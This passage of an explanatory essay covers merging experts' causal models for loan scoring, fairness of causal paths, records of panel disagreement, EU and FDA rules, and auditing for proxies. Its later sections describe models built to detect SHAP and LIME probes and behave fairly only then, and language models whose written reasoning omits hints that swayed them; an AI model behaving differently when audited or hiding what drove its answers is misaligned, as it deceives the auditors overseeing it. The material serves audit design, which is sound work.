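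Education raises repayment in every candidate except the wealth expert's, so the probability that it does is 61%. Without the income expert, the probability would have been 40% (0.20 out of 0.50). Adding this expert therefore moved it from below 50% to above, even though the lender trusts the income expert least of the three.

Part of that increase comes from a flaw in the method, which treats the experts' chances of being right as independent. If the income expert is right, the education expert's simpler model must also be right, though incomplete. The third row therefore describes an impossible case, and removing it lowers the probability from 61% to 53%. Experts who have read the same studies are also likely to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

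### Experts who studied different things

The method of Alrajeh and colleagues treats an arrow an expert leaves out as one the expert denies exists. But the education expert may never have thought about family wealth. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) therefore also records which possible causes each expert considered. In its example, one expert has studied how temperature affects a chemical reaction, and another has studied how temperature affects the production of an ingredient. The combined model takes the equation for each part from the expert who examined that part more fully.

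One expert's model "can explain" a second expert's account of a variable if the first expert considered at least the same possible causes and the first model can reproduce all the second's results under some background conditions. Suppose, for simplicity, that every borrower either repays or defaults. The education expert has considered only education and reports that graduates repay and others default. The wealth expert has considered both education and wealth, and can explain this result if the graduates had wealthy parents and the others did not. The wealth expert's model is therefore used as the combined model.

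This explanation needs two background conditions, wealthy parents and poorer parents. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest giving less weight to combinations that need many conditions, for example by dividing the weight by the number of conditions. With the same probabilities as before, 0.5 and 0.6, the education expert's model alone scores 0.20, the wealth expert's alone scores 0.30, and the combination scores 0.30/2 = 0.15. The probability that education raises repayment falls from 40% to 31%.

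The definition is too permissive in allowing a different background condition for each result. The wealth expert could use it to explain away even a trial that awarded degrees by lottery, in which the winners and losers would have had equally wealthy parents on average.

### What could settle an outright contradiction

If the education expert has considered family wealth and rejected it as a cause of repayment, neither method can reconcile the two models. The lender can still calculate weights, but these mostly reflect how much it initially trusted each expert. Friedenberg and Halpern conclude that more experiments are necessary when models cannot be combined.

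The lender could start by collecting data on family wealth and comparing borrowers whose families are equally wealthy. The education expert expects graduates' repayment rate to be 6 percentage points higher than non-graduates' at every level of wealth. The wealth expert expects 95% of borrowers from wealthy families and 85% of the rest to repay, whether or not they graduated. A gap of 2 or 3 points would suggest that both are partly right. Even a clear result could mislead, because graduates may differ from other borrowers in ways that nobody recorded, such as their health or how carefully they plan.

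A scholarship lottery would be a better test. If winning raised the chance of getting a degree by 50 percentage points, the education expert would expect the winners' repayment rate to be about 3 points higher than the losers', and the wealth expert would expect no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 87% to 90%, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group. They would also have to make sure the scholarship did not reduce the winners' debts, because smaller debts could improve repayment by themselves.

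### Why agreeing on the arrows does not settle fairness

Suppose the experts now agree on every arrow. Race affects family wealth through past discrimination, and wealth affects both education and savings. The lender's model scores applicants on education and savings. The experts can still disagree about which of these paths may legitimately lower a group's scores.

A path-specific effect is the part of a characteristic's influence that travels along a particular path. If the equations are linear, we can calculate it by multiplying the effects along the path's arrows. Suppose one racial group has $20,000 less family wealth on average, and that each $1,000 of family wealth adds 0.1 years of education and $200 of savings. The model gives 3 points for each year of education and 1 point for each $1,000 of savings.

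| Path | Calculation | Effect on average score |
|---|---|---|
| Race → wealth → education → score | −20 × 0.1 × 3 | −6 |
| Race → wealth → savings → score | −20 × 0.2 × 1 | −4 |

One expert might accept the savings path, because savings can cover a missed payslip wherever they came from, but reject the education path because rich parents can buy a better education. Another might accept education because applicants worked for their degrees, and reject savings because many people inherit them. The first would remove the 6-point effect and the second would remove the 4-point effect. Repayment data cannot decide between them, because they already agree on what the data show. (Upstart's adjustment for minority-serving colleges was a rough correction of this kind.)

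In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prefer labelling variables to judging every causal path, which they find tedious. They call a variable "resolving" if a protected characteristic influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, although they did slightly better than men within departments. An expert who regards the choice of department as a resolving variable will find no discrimination here, but another who accepts the same causal diagram may disagree because they think sexism influenced that choice.

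The default for unlabelled variables also matters. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view and a benevolent view. A sceptic objects to every path from the protected characteristic to the decision unless a resolving variable blocks it, while a benevolent expert objects only to paths through variables labelled as proxies. If the experts have labelled nothing, the sceptic objects to both paths in the lending example and the benevolent expert objects to neither.

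Removing a proxy's influence can take more than deleting it. Suppose an expert labels college as a proxy, the model scores college and income, and attending a certain college adds $5,000 to income. If the model gives 2 points for each $1,000 of income, deleting college still leaves that college's graduates with a 10-point advantage. To cancel this, the model has to keep college as an input and deduct 10 points for it:

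direct weight on the proxy = −(proxy's effect on income × weight on income)

An expert who thinks the extra income really helps people repay will object to the deduction, so the label on one variable can reopen the dispute about another.

The experts also need to agree on what a proxy is. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that no single one is clearly correct. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) attributes a causal definition to Prince and Schwarcz, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome because the protected characteristic affects the outcome, perhaps through something unrecorded. If race affects family wealth, this definition makes education a proxy in the original wealth expert's model but not in the education expert's, so resolving their dispute about causes would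 also settle whether education is a proxy.

Even perfect records may not reveal which expert's causal model is right. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on recorded data can always determine whether a model has an objectionable path, because different causal diagrams can produce exactly the same data.

Some methods combine the experts' models and impose fairness in one procedure. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, offer two algorithms that guarantee the combined model would have made the same prediction about a person if their protected characteristic had been different. They tried the algorithms only on a toy case. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) leaves open what to do if no fair model remains after the experts' diagrams are combined. These methods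 help a panel that has already chosen this definition of fairness, but not one whose members disagree about which causal paths from the protected characteristic to the prediction are acceptable.

### Why people disagree about which features are fair

Surveys of the public give some evidence on whether such disputes are mainly about facts or values. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and helps judges decide on bail. Participants rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information. They also rated each kind on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private or under the defendant's control, whether it caused the outcome, and whether it could be caused by membership of a protected group.

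Among the 196 online workers whose answers the paper reports in detail, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges. Only 21% accepted education and school behaviour. They split on personality, which 46% considered fair and 44% unfair. Participants disagreed most about the causal properties, especially whether group membership caused a feature and whether using that feature would harm protected groups.

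The team then trained one simple statistical model to predict whether a person would call a feature fair, using that person's ratings of the feature's properties. It was right 88% of the time, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair". Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people mostly share a way of reasoning about fairness and differ in what they believe about the features. If so, better data about causes could resolve many disputes.

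This conclusion is probably too optimistic. The strongest predictor by far was whether people considered a feature "relevant for making this decision". Someone who thinks a judge should ignore school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason, even if they predict reoffending. The rating would then reflect the person's moral view instead of explaining it. The ten features also did not include race or sex, which people may be more likely to reject even when they believe them to be predictive.

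*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) repeated the survey with 2,157 online workers and six kinds of decision, including loans. The properties again predicted fairness judgments well, and a model trained on one kind of decision correctly predicted about 80% of judgments on the others. Albach also replaced "relevant" with the more factual "increases accuracy". In most cases, this property alone predicted people's judgments better than the other seven together. This is stronger evidence that beliefs about validity shape what laypeople consider permissible, although people may also persuade themselves that a feature they dislike is inaccurate.

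Fairness ratings also vary with political views. For *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues surveyed 329 Americans about the fairness of using eight features in bail decisions, including race, sex and age. The team estimated that very conservative participants rated the features about one point fairer on a seven-point scale than very liberal participants did, but both groups ranked the features in nearly the same order. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did. The team did not ask participants what they believed about the causes of crime, so the political gap could reflect different values, different factual beliefs or both.

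## Recording the disagreement and auditing the model

A year after a panel excludes a feature, someone may ask why the model doesn't use it when it predicts so well. The experts may have left by then. If the only record is a mask with a 1 for that feature, nobody can tell whether the experts were unanimous, what they objected to, or whether the objection still holds. The mask also doesn't show whether the trained model avoids using the feature.

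### What a record has to hold

Each expert should write down a judgment before the discussion, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards. Elmore and colleagues could report how often their breast biopsy panel had disagreed only because its members had first judged the slides separately. The record also needs the exact question and the evidence the experts saw. If the question is "Is college relevant?", one expert may answer about prediction and another about fairness. The prostate pathologists' agreement is hard to interpret because they all knew the grade.

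Developers then have to translate the judgment into a change to the model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a public official who thinks that projects serving more people should be more likely to get funding. If the developers only penalise the model for breaking this rule, the model may still break it where doing so improves the fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. The record should therefore contain both the official's words and the developers' change. It also needs room for an expert to say that no model should make the decision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this view, but experts cannot express it on a form with one box per feature.

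Here is an invented entry for the lender whose three experts disagreed about college.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature and use | College attended, as an input to the score for personal loans |
| Model | Version 4.2, trained on loans made from 2021 to 2024 |
| Question 1 (validity) | Among applicants with the same income and credit history, will college still predict default next year? |
| Question 2 (permissibility) | If it does, may the lender score it? |
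| Evidence shown | Default rates by college, income and credit history |
| Expert 1 | Credit statistician, employed by the lender; bonus depends on loan volume |
| Expert 2 | Fair-lending lawyer, outside adviser on a fixed fee |
| Expert 3 | Education economist, no other ties to the lender |
| Answers before discussion | Expert 1: yes, yes. Expert 2: yes, no. Expert 3: no, yes |
| Answers after discussion | Expert 3 moved from "no" to "unsure" on question 1; the others did not change |
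| Rule, fixed before the experts saw the evidence | Keep college only if two experts answer yes to both questions |
| Decision | Remove college (one expert of three answered yes to both) |
| Grounds for removal | Expert 2: scoring college burdens graduates of historically Black colleges. Expert 3: the link may come from one advertising campaign in 2022 |
| Grounds of dissent | Expert 1: little else predicts repayment for people with short credit histories |
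| Change to the model | Delete college, retrain, and test whether other inputs stand in for it |
| Reopen if | Loans from outside the 2022 campaign show the same link, the law changes, or the lender wants to score another kind of loan |

The decision to remove college depends on Expert 3's doubt. If later loans removed that doubt, the lender's rule would put college back in the model over its lawyer's objection. A file that said only "removed, two to one" wouldn't show this. A lender that doesn't want that outcome can change the rule now, for example by letting an objection about permissibility exclude a reason on its own.

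The record should also list the changes that do not reopen the matter, or every update will restart the argument. American regulators already take a similar approach to medical devices. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe planned updates in advance and then make them without applying again each time. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. A panel could likewise agree that its decision stands when the model is retrained on newer loans with the same inputs, but is reopened when an input is added.

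### What developers already publish

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz argued in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) that majority labels represent some annotators' views much better than others'. They recommended publishing each annotator's labels, along with some information about the annotators' backgrounds. Soft labels preserve less of this information. If a series of cases all have soft labels of 2/3, only labels linked to individual doctors can show whether the same doctor dissented each time.

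*CrowdWorkSheets*, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues published in 2022, is a list of questions for people who build datasets. It covers how they framed the task, chose and paid annotators, analysed disagreement, turned individual answers into final labels and plan to maintain the data. A developer who answered every question would supply much of what the sample entry contains. But the answers would describe the dataset as a whole, and would not show why a panel rejected a particular feature or what would change its mind.

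In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a device's labelling describe the criteria and expertise behind the reference standard for both development and validation data. The draft's section on what manufacturers send to the agency also covers how they adjudicated clinicians' evaluations and how much the clinicians varied, but the recommended labelling does not include this variation. A hospital could therefore learn that three radiologists had set the standard without learning how often they disagreed.

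FDA's older guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images recommends reporting the number of clinicians, their qualifications and instructions, and how the manufacturer combined inconsistent readings. All this guidance is non-binding and mainly concerns whether the disease is present, so a manufacturer could follow it without recording why the radiologists reached their conclusions.

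An FDA agenda put the final version of the 2025 draft on the "B-list", for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 again include AI. Rules for medical chatbots are at an earlier stage. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI.

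### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets binding rules on data, documentation and logging for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. *Article 10*, on data governance, covers annotation, labelling and aggregation, as well as assumptions about what the data measure. Merging three experts' marks into one label plausibly counts as aggregation. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them.

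The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required documentation. A provider must identify the version of the system and describe its labelling procedures, the reasons and assumptions behind key design choices, and any trade-offs it made to comply. It must also include test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe later changes. These duties match several items in the sample entry. But neither text explicitly mentions disagreement among experts, so a provider might comply by writing "three experts, majority vote" without saying how often the vote was split.

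The logging rule in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events during its use, such as those that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. These logs can help an auditor find decisions to examine, but they don't include experts' views of a feature. Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but a borrower may not default until years later. The retention period for documentation is ten years, according to the consultancy Advisori's *Precise technical documentation for EU AI Act compliance*.

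None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses listed in Annex III | Credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

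The contents may also change for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the AI Act's duties there. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their documentation.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If removing a disputed feature counted as a significant change, a lender's supplier would have a reason to leave the feature in, because removing it would subject the supplier to the full set of duties.

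The amendment already helps auditors by letting developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the test, so it is more important to keep the results and the exact method.

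### Changing or removing the feature

In the simplest audit, the auditor changes one fact and checks whether the output changes. The Student Borrower Protection Center did this by changing only the college in its loan requests. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the model, but some altered cases will be unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with a medical degree, and the model's response to them may not reflect how it treats real applicants. A model that no longer receives college as an input passes this test automatically, even if it uses a substitute for college.

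Another method removes the feature, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called Remove and Retrain, which tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest matter. It requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model.

The two methods can seem to conflict. Suppose college and postcode almost always match, and a model gives 5 points for each. Changing only the college moves the score by 5 points. After the developers delete college and retrain, the new model gives 10 points for the postcode and is just as accurate. The first test correctly shows that the old model used college. The second shows that the lender can do without it, but not that college never mattered. The new model keeps nearly all of college's influence through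 the postcode.

### Testing for proxies

An auditor looks for substitutes by trying to predict the excluded feature, or a protected characteristic, from the model's remaining inputs. Testing one input at a time, as Upstart's monitor did, can miss combinations. Suppose people in group X rent in the city or own homes in the countryside, people in group Y own homes in the city or rent in the countryside, and all four kinds of people are equally common. Neither housing nor location alone predicts a person's group better than chance, but together they identify it every time.

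An auditor would catch this by predicting the group from all the inputs at once. But as the chest X-ray studies showed, that would not establish that the model uses the information. To establish that, the auditor also has to change the suspected substitute.

| What the model does | Can other inputs predict college? | Does changing college move the score? | Does changing postcode move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
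| Uses college | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uses postcode instead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses neither | Yes | No | No |

*Three invented models trained on applicants whose postcodes reveal their college.*

Even the second row does not prove that postcode is only a substitute, since postcode might predict repayment independently. To check this, the auditor would have to compare applicants from different postcodes who attended the same college.

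Image and language models have no single input to change, so researchers erase the information from the model's internal features. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with grammatical information in a language model. For comparison, they also erased the same amount of random information, because any damage to a model may change its output. How easily they could read a property from the model did not predict how much the model relied on it. Erasure may be incomplete, as Askari and Golnari found with chest X-rays, or it may destroy legitimate information that overlaps with the target.

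### Testing where the disputed link is broken

If the panel excluded a feature as a shortcut, the auditor can build test data in which that feature no longer predicts the answer. For chest drains, the auditor would use X-rays in which drains are equally common among patients with and without a collapsed lung. A model that has learned to detect a collapsed lung should find it about as often in patients without drains as in patients with them, provided it is equally visible in both groups.

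Collapsed lungs without a drain may be scarce. Suppose a model finds 90% of collapsed lungs when there is a drain and 80% when there isn't. An auditor would need about 200 patients with a drain and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If only one patient in ten has no drain, the auditor would have to collect about 2,000 cases of collapsed lung.

Lenders have a harder problem because they see repayment only on loans they made. If the old model refused most graduates of South, the few it approved were probably unusual, so their records are a poor guide to how the rest would have repaid. A lender could get better data by approving some applicants at random, but more loans would default.

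A test of this kind covers only the link that the auditor thought to break. Friedrich and colleagues' skin-lesion model would have passed a test on coloured patches while relying on dark corners. This kind of test also can't show that a model doesn't use a banned feature when that feature really predicts the outcome. To check that, the auditor has to return to changing the feature and looking for proxies.

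### Why explanation methods disagree

Auditors often start with attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to an output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Almost all the time, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting results. They worried most when methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature had raised or lowered the output.

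Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If one method ranks college, income and debt highest, in that order, and another ranks income, debt and savings highest, they share two of three features, or 67%. The share of features with the same rank in both lists is zero. An auditor checking whether college is among the top three would get opposite answers from the two methods.

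The team tested six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. The team then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Sometimes two methods disagree and neither is wrong. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or attended North, and an applicant has both. Changing either one alone doesn't affect the decision, so a method that changes one fact at a time gives both a score of zero. SHAP, a popular method, adds the facts in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Starting from an applicant with neither, whichever fact is added first produces the approval and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. The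 panel's record should therefore define "not relying on college", or a developer can choose the method that gives the more convenient result.

Developers can train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about it. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the loss that rewards agreement between two explanation methods. On housing data, this raised the share of feature pairs that two other methods ranked in the same order of importance from 56% to 79%. The models lost some accuracy but still did better than simple linear ones. Some of the agreement may be genuine, because the training may make the model behave more like a linear one, which is easier to explain. But Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus does not inherently make a model more interpretable, and methods that agree can be wrong in the same way.

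A dishonest developer can also design a model to mislead attribution methods. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, probe a model with artificial variations of a real case. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that detected these artificial inputs and made non-discriminatory predictions for them. Attributions are therefore best used to suggest which feature to change or remove next.

### A language model's written reasoning

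An auditor can ask a language model to write out its reasons in plain English, but the explanation may omit something that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

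Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), on models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and the percentages may not apply to their successors. But an auditor who reads only the written reasoning still cannot tell when it leaves out something that influenced the answer.

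The remedy is again to change the input. Suppose a lender uses a language model to review 1,000 applications. Because such models can give different answers to the same question, the auditor first runs every application twice without changing anything, and 30 decisions differ. When the auditor changes only the college, 80 decisions differ. College therefore accounts for roughly 50 of them, whatever reasons appear in the model's written explanations. Those explanations are still worth keeping, because if one cites college as a reason for refusal, the auditor can test whether college affects the decisions.

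### Who should audit

The developers know the model best but also have the most to lose from a bad result. Besides the model's answers, an outsider needs the training data to retrain the model and access to its internal features to erase information. Upstart gave its monitor access to its systems, but companies rarely do this without outside pressure.

The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. Among the stand-alone systems in Annex III, its scheme for outside assessors covers only biometric systems, such as face recognition, so a credit-scoring company will assess itself. The amended Act lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. These bodies can obtain only the documents the company created, which is a good reason to explicitly require records of disagreement.

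The experts who made the decision should not be the only people to check it, but they can help design the tests. Expert 3, who suspects the 2022 advertising campaign, is well placed to say which loans would prove that suspicion wrong. Expert 1, who dissented, wants the model to use college again and so has good reason to look for harm that its removal has caused.

### Whether to name the dissenters

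Recording the experts' names lets readers check for conflicts of interest and see whether the same person loses every vote, but it also discourages frankness. Supreme Court justices sign their dissents, but they have their jobs for life. An outside adviser who hopes to be hired again may avoid writing that a profitable feature is a proxy for race. The lender may also prefer that the adviser leave this out, because a plaintiff could use a written warning in court.

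A company can give each expert a code that stays the same across decisions, publish the experts' professions and interests, and leave the key to the codes with an outside auditor. A reader could then follow one expert's judgments without knowing who the expert was. This works better for a large group, such as the 54 pathologists in the prostate study, than for a panel of three with one lawyer, because colleagues would recognise the lawyer at once. Under European privacy law, coded records generally remain personal data for anyone who can link them to a person.

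For a small panel, the company could publish the votes and grounds without linking them to professions, and show the full entry only to the auditor. The public then couldn't judge whether Expert 1's bonus had influenced the vote. Under any arrangement, the experts need to know who will see what before they write their first answers, and dissenters should be free to sign their names.
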